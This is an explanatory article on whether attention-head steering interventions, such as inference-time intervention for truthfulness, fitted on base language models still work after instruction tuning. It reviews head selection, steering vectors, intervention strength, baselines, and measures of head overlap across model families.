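# Transferring attention-head interventions from base language models to instruction-tuned versions

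## Attention heads, instruction tuning and what transfer means

Developers build most conversational AI systems in two stages. They first train a base model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation, refuse some requests or reason at length, which produces a tuned model. The public mostly uses tuned models, while researchers who study model internals often work on base models.

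That research produced a way to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. The researcher picks a few attention heads, which are small units inside the network, and adds a fixed vector to the output of each one while the model runs. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used this method to get more truthful answers from LLaMA. An intervention fitted to a base model may or may not still work after instruction tuning. Testing this takes care, because "transfer" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

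### What an attention head computes

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. Each layer adds to it twice, first through its attention heads and then through an MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. Only the heads move information from one token to another.

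A head works in three steps. It multiplies every token's residual vector by a matrix, which gives a much shorter "value" vector for each token. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors of the current token and the tokens before it. The weights come from matching a "query" vector, computed from the current token, against a "key" vector computed from each of the others. Finally it multiplies the average by an output matrix, which brings it back to full width, and adds the result to the stream. The heads in a layer run side by side and their contributions simply add up:

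$$x'_l = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} O_{l,h}\, z_{l,h}$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual vector that enters layer $l$, $z_{l,h}$ is the weighted average that head $h$ computes, $O_{l,h}$ is the head's output matrix, $H$ is the number of heads in the layer, and $x'_l$ is the vector passed to the MLP layer. The interventions act on $z_{l,h}$ before the output matrix is applied.

LLaMA-7B, the smallest model in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), has 32 layers of 32 heads and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. That makes 1,024 heads, each with a $z$ of 128 numbers. The 7B model in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) has 28 layers of 28 heads, or 784 heads. Each group of seven heads shares one set of keys and values, but every head has its own queries and therefore its own $z$. Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its index within the layer.

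### What tuning changes and what it leaves alone

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail the two usual kinds of tuning, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For instruction tuning, the developers collected 27,540 prompts with good answers and trained the base model to predict the answers, ignoring its errors on the prompts. For RLHF, which followed, annotators wrote prompts and chose the better of two responses, making more than a million comparisons. The developers trained two reward models to predict those choices, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and then trained the chat model towards responses that scored well. For part of this training, they sampled several responses to a prompt and trained the model on the one with the highest score.

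Instruction tuning does not add or remove attention heads. Head 18 of layer 14, for example, exists in both the base model and the tuned one, and its matrices have the same shape in both. The tuned model's matrices start with the base model's values, which tuning then changes. The input usually changes too, because a tuned model's input is formatted with a chat template, which puts fixed markers around each turn of a conversation.

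How far the weights move depends mainly on how much further training there is. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models to detect whether one derives from another. One of its measures is the cosine similarity between two models' weights, which is 1 when the weights point in the same direction. The similarity is 0.9985 between Llama 2 7B and Vicuna v1.5, a chat model made from it. If the norm of the weights stayed the same, they changed by about 5% of that norm. The similarity falls to 0.53 for CodeLLaMA, which was trained on a further 500 billion tokens from the same base. OpenLLaMA, which has a similar design but was pretrained separately, scores about 0.02 against a Llama 2 derivative.

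The kind of tuning also matters. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) covers ten models and seven training algorithms. It reports that reinforcement learning left most parameters effectively unchanged, in some cases updating as few as 5% of them, while supervised tuning made much denser changes. Instruction tuning might therefore disturb the heads more than RLHF does, though a sparse update can still change the few heads that matter.

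The main reason to expect transfer to work is that a tuned model starts in its base model's coordinates and its weights move only a little during tuning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. The same is true of the 128-number space of a single head's output. Two models from separate pretraining runs therefore have no reason to share coordinates, even if they behave alike, and a vector from one would be close to noise in the other.

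That justifies trying a transfer, but it is weak evidence that the transfer will work. A 5% change is enough to turn a text predictor into an assistant, so it must matter somewhere in the model. Zhang and colleagues also measure the heads more directly. They change one word in a prompt, record how attention shifts across all heads, and compare the resulting profiles between models. Vicuna v1.5 scores 0.9986 against Llama 2, and even CodeLLaMA scores 0.989. But the measure pools all the heads, so a few could change function without much effect on the score. It also covers only where heads attend, not what information they pass along.

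### An intervention in three parts

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, give a definition that fits most of the methods in this field. An intervention consists of a set of $K$ heads, one vector $v_{l,h}$ for each head in the set, and a strength $\alpha$ that multiplies all the vectors. While the model runs, each chosen head's output becomes

$$z_{l,h} + \alpha\, v_{l,h}$$

and every other head stays as it was.

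Methods differ in how they choose the heads and the vector. Li and colleagues train a probe (a small classifier) on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and keep the heads whose probes do best. Yin and colleagues instead train scaling factors on every head and keep the heads whose factors grow largest. The vector can be the difference between a head's average outputs on true and false answers, or it can be trained. Researchers usually set the strength by trial and error, since too little has no effect and too much damages the answers.

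The vector passes through the head's output matrix, which adds $\alpha\, O_{l,h}\, v_{l,h}$ to the residual stream and so affects every later layer. Tuning may have altered the output matrix, the later layers or both. A vector that moves the base model towards the truth can therefore have a different effect in the tuned model even if the head's own output has not changed.

### Four things that transfer can mean

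A claim that an intervention "transfers" from a base model to a tuned one could be any of these:

1. Selection: scoring the heads afresh in the tuned model picks out the same heads as in the base model.
2. Role: those heads have the same causal part in the behaviour, so that removing or replacing their output has the same effect in both models.
3. Vectors: the vectors fitted in the base model push the tuned model's behaviour the intended way.
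4. Strength: the value of $\alpha$ that suits the base model also suits the tuned one.

Selection is the easiest to check. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) scores heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B by how well the match between their queries and keys picks out the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Heads (18, 3), (20, 4) and (21, 11) are among the best in both the base model and its instruction-tuned version, across four languages. This is good evidence that the same heads score well, but it doesn't show whether either model depends on them, because the score measures what information can be read from a head, and the model may make little use of that information. Testing a head's role requires intervening on it, either by ablation (removing its contribution) or by cross-model patching (replacing its output with that of the same head in the related model).

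The same heads can be selected in both models even when the base model's vectors fail after tuning. Suppose, as an invented example, that head 7 of layer 12 outputs two numbers. In the base model, its output averages (3, 1) on true answers and (1, 1) on false ones, so the vector from false to true is (2, 0). After tuning, the averages are (1, 3) and (1, 1), with the same scatter around them, so the vector is (0, 2). A fresh probe in each model separates true from false equally well, so the head gets the same score in both, and a researcher who compared the two head sets would report agreement.

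Adding the base model's vector in the tuned model moves an output at the false average from (1, 1) to (3, 1). This increases its distance from the true average, (1, 3), from 2 to about 2.8, and a higher strength increases it further. A vector recomputed in the tuned model, (0, 2), would have moved the output exactly to the true average.

An intervention with the right heads and the right direction can still have the wrong strength. Li and colleagues scale each vector by the standard deviation of the head's output along it, so $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations. If instruction tuning halved that standard deviation, a vector that kept its base-model scaling would shift the head's output by $2\alpha$ of the tuned model's standard deviations. The vector could then seem to have failed when a smaller $\alpha$ would have fixed the problem.

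### The comparisons a test needs

The baseline for a transferred intervention has to be the tuned model without the intervention, not the base model, since tuning alone may have changed the behaviour in question.

Randomly chosen heads provide a baseline for judging methods of choosing heads, and that baseline can be surprisingly high. Yin and colleagues trained vectors for 32 heads of Llama 2 7B, about 3% of the total, choosing the heads by several methods and also at random. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unmodified model got 28.4% right, compared with 46.6% with random heads and 58.1% with heads chosen by their own method. On CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relationships, the figures were 64.7%, 88.0% and 89.7%, so random heads produced over nine tenths of the gain. The baseline may well be lower for vectors that are simple differences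 of averages, since training can make almost any head useful. Still, an improvement over the unmodified model is not enough to show that the choice of heads mattered. In Llama 2 13B, heads chosen for a different task could even do worse on TruthfulQA than random ones.

The upper benchmark is refitting, which means choosing heads and computing vectors afresh in the tuned model, with the same method and the same amount of data. Suppose a tuned model answers 40% of questions truthfully without intervention, 43% with random heads, 52% with heads and vectors from the base model, and 60% after refitting (these figures are also invented). The transferred intervention achieves 12 of the 20 points that refitting gains over the untouched model, or 9 of the 17 points that it gains over random heads. Without the refitted figure, nobody could tell whether reaching 52% captured most of the available gain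 or a small part of it. A good refitted result shows only that the method works in the tuned model, and is not itself evidence of transfer.

When transfer falls short, it helps to test a mixed condition that keeps the base model's heads but uses new vectors computed for them in the tuned model. If performance recovers, as it would in the two-number example, the problem was the old vectors rather than the choice of heads. Each condition also needs its own search over $\alpha$, unless the experiment is testing strength itself.

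Two studies from 2026 take precautions that suit tests of this sort. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) set its cut-offs before the full runs of its main follow-up experiments. It counts transfer as substantial when its measure reaches 0.6, partial from 0.3 to 0.6, and null below 0.3 or when the confidence interval includes zero. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) checks that its procedure can detect a success by running the same kind of intervention on a case where earlier work had found a reusable direction. This guards against mistaking a broken procedure for a negative result.

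### Which models descend from which

Transfer from a base model to a tuned one only makes sense within a lineage, which is a base model and the models developers trained from its weights. Many of the experiments use one of three lineages.

| Base model | Tuned model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Alpaca 7B | Supervised, 52,000 instruction examples |
| LLaMA-7B | Vicuna 7B v1.1 and v1.3 | Supervised, conversations that users had shared |
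| Llama 2 | Llama 2-Chat | Supervised, then RLHF |
| Llama 2 | Vicuna v1.5 | Supervised, conversations that users had shared |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Supervised, over 1 million examples, then two stages of reinforcement learning |

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made Alpaca, the simplest case, by training LLaMA-7B for three hours on examples generated by an OpenAI model, using supervised training alone. Llama 2-Chat and Qwen2.5-Instruct went through much longer training processes, so a result from Alpaca may not hold for them.

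The name Vicuna covers models with different bases. According to the version list from FastChat, the project that distributes Vicuna, v0, v1.1 and v1.3 are based on the original LLaMA, and v1.5 is based on Llama 2. The amount of training data also differs. LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, reports about 70,000 conversations for v1.1 and, in its *vicuna 7b v1.5* model card, about 125,000 for v1.5. The 7B versions of LLaMA and Llama 2 have the same grid of heads, so code that edits head (14, 18) in one will also run on the other. But Llama 2 was pretrained separately, on 2 trillion tokens against 1 trillion for LLaMA-7B, so there is no reason to expect heads at the same position to do the same thing. If vectors from Llama 2 failed in Vicuna v1.3, the failure would not be evidence about tuning, because the two models also have different pretraining.

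## Truthfulness interventions on LLaMA and its chat versions

Li and colleagues tried their method, inference-time intervention (ITI), on LLaMA-7B and on two models fine-tuned from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. It raised truthfulness in all three, and more in the fine-tuned models than in LLaMA-7B. Li and colleagues fitted the intervention separately in each model, so their result doesn't show whether the heads and vectors from LLaMA-7B would have worked in the other two.

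### How ITI finds and uses its heads

ITI requires examples of a model reading true and false answers, which come from TruthfulQA. This dataset has 817 questions, each with several reference answers labelled true or false, for a total of 5,918 question-answer pairs. The procedure has six steps.

1. The model reads each pair, and the researcher records the output $z_{l,h}$ of every head at the last token of the answer.
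2. For each head separately, the researcher trains a linear probe to predict the label from the vector. The probe takes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers and converts it to a probability.
3. The researcher ranks the heads by how accurately their probes label pairs kept out of training. The best head in LLaMA-7B reaches 83.3%, where tossing a coin would get 50%.
4. The top $K$ heads become the head set. With the usual $K = 48$, that is 4.7% of the heads in LLaMA-7B.
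5. For each chosen head, the researcher subtracts its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction $\theta_{l,h}$. The researcher also measures $\sigma_{l,h}$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction.
6. As the model writes an answer, the program changes each chosen head's output, at every new token, to

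$$z_{l,h} + \alpha\,\sigma_{l,h}\,\theta_{l,h}$$

In the notation used earlier, the intervention vector $v_{l,h}$ is $\sigma_{l,h}\theta_{l,h}$. The probes are used only to choose the heads, not to compute the shift. At the usual strength of $\alpha = 15$, each chosen head's output moves 15 standard deviations towards the true side. A head would almost never produce such an extreme output without the intervention, so the later layers receive inputs that were rare or absent in training.

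If $S_l$ is the set of chosen heads in layer $l$, their shifts together add this vector to the residual stream:

$$b_l = \alpha \sum_{h \in S_l} \sigma_{l,h}\, O_{l,h}\, \theta_{l,h}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the input, so the intervention is one constant vector per layer, called a bias. Developers can store these biases with the model's weights, and the edited model then runs at practically the same speed as the original.

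This makes ITI easy to distribute, and several "honest LLaMA" models are available for download. One of the ITI paper's authors released *honest_llama2_chat_7B* under the account likenneth. A second account, jujipotle, released an edited base model, *honest_llama_7B*, and edited chat models such as *honest_llama2_chat_70B* and *honest_llama3_8B_instruct*. The stored biases would also make a transfer test easy to run, since anyone could copy them from an edited base model into a tuned version of the same base model.

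### Larger gains after tuning

Li and colleagues tested the method with two-fold cross-validation. They split the questions in half, chose heads and computed vectors on one half, measured the effect on the other, and then swapped the halves. They therefore never tested vectors on the questions used to fit them, though both halves share the style and subject matter of one benchmark.

A model can score perfectly on truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" to everything. The main measure for written answers therefore multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 trained to judge whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative.

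| Model | Without ITI (%) | With ITI (%) | Gain (points) | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 42.3 | 11.8 | 17% |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 65.1 | 32.6 | 48% |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 74.0 | 22.5 | 46% |

The three models start from different scores, so the last column shows how much of the remaining gap ITI closed. It closed almost half in both tuned models and about a sixth in the base model. Alpaca and LLaMA-7B start only two points apart, so room for improvement can't explain why ITI closed more of the gap in Alpaca.

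One possible explanation is that tuning made the later layers respond more strongly to the same intervention. Tuning may also have taught the model to answer cautiously, in a way that the intervention triggers. Or the new ranking may have found better heads in the tuned models. The scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because the heads, the vectors and the model all change from one row of the table to the next.

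For the same reason, all three rows are refitted results. They show that a probe can still read truthfulness from some of a tuned model's heads, and that intervening on those heads still works. This was worth establishing because instruction tuning could have scrambled the signal or made the model insensitive to it. A test of transfer would have needed another row, in which the heads and vectors from LLaMA-7B were used in Alpaca.

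### What the push costs

Answers become less informative as they become more truthful. Yin and colleagues measured both effects in the Llama 2 base models, using GPT-4 as the judge. In the 7B model, ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 35.7% to 52.3% and cut the share of informative ones from 92.7% to 81.4%. The product of the two shares still rose, from 33.1% to 42.6%, which is close to what Li and colleagues found in the original LLaMA. In the 13B model, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and the product rose only from 36.3% to 36.8%.

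Some of the new answers are clearly worse than the old ones. For the TruthfulQA question of why snakes stretch out near other animals, the reference answer is that they do it for warmth. The unmodified 7B model answered that they do it to intimidate the other animals, and with ITI it answered that snakes don't do this at all.

The intervention also affects the model's predictions on text unrelated to the questions. Li and colleagues measure this effect on ordinary web text using cross-entropy and KL divergence. Cross-entropy measures how poorly the model predicts the next token on average, so higher values are worse. KL divergence measures how much the edited model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's, and is zero if they are identical.

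Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, reran ITI on a 7B Llama 2 model. Cross-entropy rose from 2.53 to 2.65, an increase of about 13% in perplexity on ordinary text, and KL divergence was 0.40. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions rose from 33.5% to 36.4%. They call the model Llama 2 7B in the text but list it as the chat version in the results table. It was probably the chat version, since the 33.5% baseline is close to the 33.7% that Yin and colleagues measured for that model, and they measured 28.4% for the base model.

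### Whether the settings carry over

The usual settings, 48 heads and a strength of 15, come from LLaMA-7B. IBM's documentation for *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, part of a toolkit for steering models, lists them as the paper's defaults for that model. Many people have since used the same settings elsewhere. The toolkit also accepts a fixed list of heads and ready-made vectors, which a transfer experiment needs.

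For example, jujipotle lists $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$ for both the published edit of LLaMA-7B and that of the 70B chat model. The larger model has 80 layers of 64 heads, so 48 heads are 0.9% of its total, compared with 4.7% in LLaMA-7B. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) keeps the percentage fixed. Its version of ITI for Qwen3.5-9B can use only 128 heads, because eight of that model's layers use full attention. It selects six heads, again 4.7%, and keeps the strength at 15.

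Yin and colleagues searched for the best strength by trying a range of values on validation data for each of their datasets. A strength of 15 worked well on all of them, which is moderately good evidence that it is a sensible default.

Even if a strength of 15 suits both the base and chat models when ITI is refitted to each, this is weak evidence that the same strength would suit a vector transferred between them. Refitting measures each head's standard deviation again, whereas a transferred vector keeps the base model's scaling, so the same strength could be wrong for it.

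### Llama 2 and vectors learned by training

Yin and colleagues ran ITI on both the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, the closest later counterpart to the 2023 comparison. Their main measure is MC1, a multiple-choice score. For each question, the model separately assigns a probability to each of four or five candidate answers, and it gets the point only if the true answer has the highest probability. MC1 does not use a judge, and a model cannot raise its score by declining to comment.

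On this measure, ITI raised the base model's score from 28.4% to 33.4% and the chat model's from 33.7% to 40.0%. These gains of 5.0 and 6.3 points are much closer together than those for LLaMA-7B and Alpaca. The tuned model's large advantage in 2023 may therefore have been partly due to the use of written answers, where a change of tone can affect the score, or to how Alpaca and Vicuna were tuned. Two model lineages and two different measures are not enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

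ITI also lowered the chat model's scores on tests unrelated to TruthfulQA, from 76.5% to 72.7% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and from 40.3% to 37.3% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question. Guessing alone gets 25% on MMLU, so the model lost about a fifth of its margin above chance. Hoscilowicz and colleagues saw no drop on MMLU, where their score stayed at 38.5%, but their KL divergence in that test was only 0.04, so their intervention was evidently much weaker.

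Yin and colleagues' own method, LoFiT, keeps ITI's general form and learns both parts by training. In its first stage, every head in the model gets a vector of scaling factors $A_{l,h}$, one for each number in its output:

$$z_{l,h} \leftarrow (1 + A_{l,h}) \odot z_{l,h}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The factors start close to zero, so the model initially behaves almost exactly as before. The model's own weights stay frozen during training. A penalty pulls every factor towards zero, so a factor stays large only if it improves the answers. After training, the heads with the largest factors form the head set.

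The second stage discards the factors and trains one offset vector for each chosen head. For TruthfulQA, both stages train the model to prefer the true answer to the false one in each pair. LoFiT has no separate strength setting, because training determines both the length and the direction of each vector.

| Llama 2 7B version and test | No intervention (%) | ITI (%) | LoFiT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
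| Base, TruthfulQA MC1 | 28.4 | 33.4 | 56.3 |
| Chat, TruthfulQA MC1 | 33.7 | 40.0 | 54.5 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 76.5 | 72.7 | 76.7 |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 62.9 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| Chat, MMLU | 40.3 | 37.3 | 40.5 |

The LoFiT figures here are for interventions on about 10% of the heads. LoFiT gained far more than ITI in both versions, without the losses elsewhere in the chat model. The chat model's lead of about five points disappeared, and the base model did slightly better once training could set the vectors freely. As with ITI, the training was done separately in each version.

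In another experiment on the base model, Yin and colleagues separated the effect of the choice of heads from that of the vectors. They trained LoFiT's vectors for the 32 heads that ITI's probes select, which raised MC1 to 57.1%, compared with 33.4% for ITI with its own vectors. Switching to the heads that LoFiT selects added only one more point. Even the random heads described earlier did much better with trained vectors than ITI's heads did with averaged ones.

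In this model, the vectors account for most of the difference between the two methods. A study that finds the same top heads before and after tuning has checked the choice of heads, which affects the score less than the vectors do.

The effects of the trained vectors are only partly understood. Yin and colleagues mapped some of the vectors to the vocabulary words they make more likely. These included "except" and "rarely" for head (16, 15), and "actual" and "Actually" for head (12, 0). Such words are useful for correcting misconceptions, as TruthfulQA's true answers often do. The method may partly learn to phrase answers as corrections, which would suit this benchmark better than factual questions in general.

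ITI can also fail in a base model. In Gemma-7B, it lowered MC1 from 31.5% to 29.7%. So if an intervention fails in a tuned model, it is worth checking whether it worked in the base model.

### One strength for every question

ITI adds the same constant for every question, so its strength cannot vary between questions. In *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of this limit by putting questions to Llama 2-Chat 7B at strengths of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. The model answered some questions correctly only at low strengths and others only at high ones. It did not answer one question, about a red flag with a gold star, correctly at any of the five strengths.

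Their system, LITO, chooses a strength for each question. It generates an answer at each of the five strengths, which takes five runs of the model per question, and summarises each answer by averaging the model's last-layer vectors over the answer's tokens. A small recurrent network reads the five summaries in order of strength and predicts which answers are correct. Of those, LITO returns the one in which the model was most confident. If the network predicts that all five are wrong, LITO returns "I have no comment".

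Fatahi Bayat and colleagues score by the geometric mean of accuracy and truthfulness, counting a refusal to comment as truthful but not accurate. The ITI column below uses whichever of the five fixed strengths did best on the test, which nobody could know in advance.

| Model and test | No intervention | ITI, best fixed strength | LITO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, Natural Questions | 29.2 | 31.7 | 38.8 |
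| Llama 2-Chat 13B, Natural Questions | 32.7 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna 7B, Natural Questions | 30.0 | 30.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 49.9 | 49.6 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B, TruthfulQA | 52.4 | 52.8 | 54.3 |
| Vicuna 7B, TruthfulQA | 43.1 | 41.5 | 45.0 |

LITO's advantage is clear on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and small or absent on TruthfulQA. Part of the advantage comes from LITO's ability to decline to answer, not from adjusting the intervention strength. A simpler rule, which uses no trained network, takes the most confident of the five answers and declines if that confidence is below 0.6. It scores 33.5 for Llama 2-Chat 7B on Natural Questions, achieving nearly half of LITO's gain.

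The Vicuna result on TruthfulQA is more surprising. Li and colleagues reported a gain of 22.5 points for Vicuna, but Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that even the best of five strengths left the model slightly worse off than no intervention. The two experiments differ in several ways. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues push along the probe's weights, while Li and colleagues use the difference between averages. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also use a prompt that gives five worked examples and tells the model to say "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. This prompt may already produce much of the caution that ITI would otherwise add.

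Since the best intervention strength varies this much between questions within one model, a transfer experiment would be most informative if it reported scores at many strengths for both the transferred and the refitted vectors.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and most recent work on ITI starts from a tuned model and does not use its base model. One partial exception is *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), which compares ITI on the older Llama 2-Chat with a head-gating method that can use scores from the base model.

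*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reports the most negative recent result. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, ITI did not improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct overall at any of three strengths. At the best strength, truthful answers rose from 66% to 68%, but informative answers fell from 69% to 65%, and answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 59% to 56%.

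Sun's explanation is that newer tuned models have less room to improve. Without any intervention, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 61% on the full benchmark and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about 76%, which is already higher than Vicuna's score with ITI in 2023. On this account, tuning now gives the models most of what ITI used to add. The remaining errors may require reasoning, and prompting Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason step by step raised its score to 73%.

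The explanation is plausible, but this is a weak test of ITI. A drop of three points on 100 questions is a difference of only three answers. Sun also had to write a new implementation because the original code did not support Llama 3. The strengths tested were 0.5, 1 and 5, all far below the usual 15, and a proper search might have found a gain or a larger loss.

Scores in the same study depended on the AI judge, which is a good reason not to compare scores across papers. Two judges scored identical answers from the unmodified model at 59% and 70%. For a different method in the study, the score rose by 1 point with one judge and fell by 21 with the other. Li and colleagues used one trained judge, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, so their 2023 scores cannot be reproduced exactly.

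Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, are more optimistic about newer models, if the heads are chosen differently. Their method keeps ITI's averaged vectors but replaces its linear probes with a small network trained for each head, which compresses the head's output into a short sequence of discrete codes. The method then learns which sequences are typical of true and false answers, and ranks the heads by how well their sequences distinguish the two. It also intervenes more strongly on higher-ranked heads. Across eight Llama and Qwen models, the method beat ITI on truthfulness by a relative 20% on average.

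For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Zhan and colleagues plot the top 48 heads under each method, and the two sets barely overlap. Which heads count as truthful therefore depends heavily on the method used to find them. Hoscilowicz and colleagues found something similar in Llama 2, where a non-linear probe detected truthfulness in many more heads than a linear one, especially in the first six layers. Swapping the probe and averaging over several tokens raised their MC1 score from 36.4% to 50.2%. A comparison between a base model and its tuned version has to use the same method in both, because otherwise differences caused by the method will look like effects of tuning.

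Probe scores can also fail to distinguish between heads. *RealControlBench* (2026) applied ITI to simple instructions, such as ending a response with a fixed phrase. Probes on 650 heads separated compliant responses from the rest perfectly. ITI needed only 48 heads, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decided which ones it used, and the intervention succeeded 0% of the time. On such a task, two models could share hundreds of heads with perfect probe scores without sharing any head that controls the behaviour. Truthfulness is harder to detect, and the best head in LLaMA-7B reaches a probe accuracy of 83.3%, so the scores can still rank the heads.

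## Whether tuning changes which heads score highest

Most of the heads that score highest in a base model still do so in its text-only tuned version, according to studies that compare the two directly. Those studies cover heads that copy facts out of a long text and heads that control whether the model answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training. The evidence on truthfulness is less direct, because the main study compares text models with image-reading models built from them and probably did not score individual heads. Heads that respond to instructions seem to change more, and tuning is meant to teach models to follow instructions.

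### Correlation and overlap

Suppose a researcher has scored every head in a base model and again in its tuned version. Correlation compares the two full lists. If head $i$ scores $a_i$ in the base model and $b_i$ in the tuned one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

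Pearson correlation is 1 when one list of scores is an increasing linear function of the other, and close to 0 when the two are unrelated. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores.

Overlap ignores everything except the top $K$ heads in each list. The usual measure, Jaccard overlap, divides the number of heads the two sets share by the number that appear in either set. If they share $s$ heads, it is

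$$J = \frac{s}{2K - s}$$

ITI usually selects 48 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B. Two random sets of that size share $48 \times 48 / 1{,}024 = 2.25$ heads on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.024.

An intervention edits only the chosen heads, so the overlap between the two models' top heads is more relevant to transfer than the correlation between their scores. Overlap can be modest even when correlation is high, because correlation also reflects agreement on the hundreds of heads that nobody would choose, while tiny differences near the cut-off can determine which heads are in the top 48. The table shows roughly how many heads two sets of 48 would share if the scores in the two models followed a joint normal distribution.

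| Correlation | Heads shared out of 48 | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 40 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 0.46 |
| 0.77 | 22 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 15 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 0.02 |

How much overlap a given correlation implies depends on how the scores are distributed. If two models each have 1,000 heads, of which 50 score 0.5 and the rest score 0, and 40 of the top 50 are the same in both models, the correlation is 0.79 and the Jaccard overlap is 0.67. A correlation just under 0.8 can therefore mean that two models share fewer than half of their top heads or four fifths of them.

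Correlation can also come from depth alone. If late layers score higher than early ones in both models, the two lists will correlate even if the order of the heads within each layer differs completely.

### How well one model agrees with itself

Head scores are estimated from a limited number of examples, so selecting heads twice in the same model, with different examples, rarely gives exactly the same set. The overlap between two such selections in the base model is the most overlap to expect between the base model's heads and the tuned model's.

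Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how repeatable head selection is in *From Copying to Composition*. Their prompts define endings for made-up words, show three of the four possible combinations and ask for the fourth. A model can work out the right form from the definitions or wrongly copy the most similar example. In each model, they picked the five heads that push hardest towards the right answer and the five that push hardest towards the copied one, then repeated the selection on a second set of prompts.

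In five of the six models that usually prefer the right answer, the two selections of right-answer heads shared four or all five heads (a Jaccard overlap of 0.67 to 1). In the sixth, OLMo-2-13B, they shared three (0.43). In the Pythia models, which tend to copy, they shared between two (0.25) and four (0.67). No weights changed between the two selections, so if a base model and its tuned version shared four of five heads on this task, the one that differed would not be evidence that tuning had changed anything.

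These figures apply to very small sets and one scoring method. A set of 48 heads could be more or less stable, depending on how many heads score close to the cut-off, so each study needs to repeat the measurement for itself.

Tied scores cause the opposite error, by making two models look more alike than they are. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares a model with a version in which 75% of the weights are zero. The two models' top ten heads had a Jaccard overlap of 0.666 when a fixed rule broke ties, but only about 0.028 when ties were broken at random, although the scores were the same. A fixed rule, such as taking the lowest-numbered head first, favours the same positions in both models.

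Many of 1,024 heads must tie on probe accuracy, because a probe tested on 292 examples can reach only about 300 different accuracies. A careful comparison would break ties at random many times and report the average overlap.

### Truth Scores within a model family

*The Truth Stays in the Family* is the largest study of whether truthfulness scores survive further training. Its Truth Score resembles the probe accuracy that ITI uses to rank heads, except that each question comes with a passage containing the answer. In one example, the passage says that the actress Isla Fisher was born in Oman, and the question asks which star of a certain film was born there. The researchers give the model the passage, the question and either a truthful or a hallucinated answer, then record its activations at the last token of the answer.

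For each head, they train a linear probe on four fifths of the examples to tell the two kinds of answer apart, then test it on the remaining fifth. They repeat this five times, testing on a different fifth each time, and average the five accuracies to get the Truth Score. The score measures how well a linear probe can detect from the head whether an answer agrees with the supplied text, whereas ITI's probes on TruthfulQA depend only on the model's own knowledge.

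The study concentrates on two text models and the image-reading models trained from them: Vicuna-7B, with its descendants LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, and Qwen2.5-7B, with its descendants Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-Omni. When the researchers probed a text model and its descendants with the same dataset, the Truth Scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.98. In one of the more demanding comparisons, the text model read a description of a scene while its descendant was shown the image.

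The correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.64 when the datasets also differed, with Vicuna probed on text questions and the LLaVA models on a separate set of questions about images. If the scores were normally distributed, two models with a correlation of 0.6 would share only about 15 of their top 48 heads. But these lower correlations reflect the change of dataset as well as the change of model. Measuring Vicuna's correlation with itself across two text datasets would help separate the two effects, and that correlation might not be much higher.

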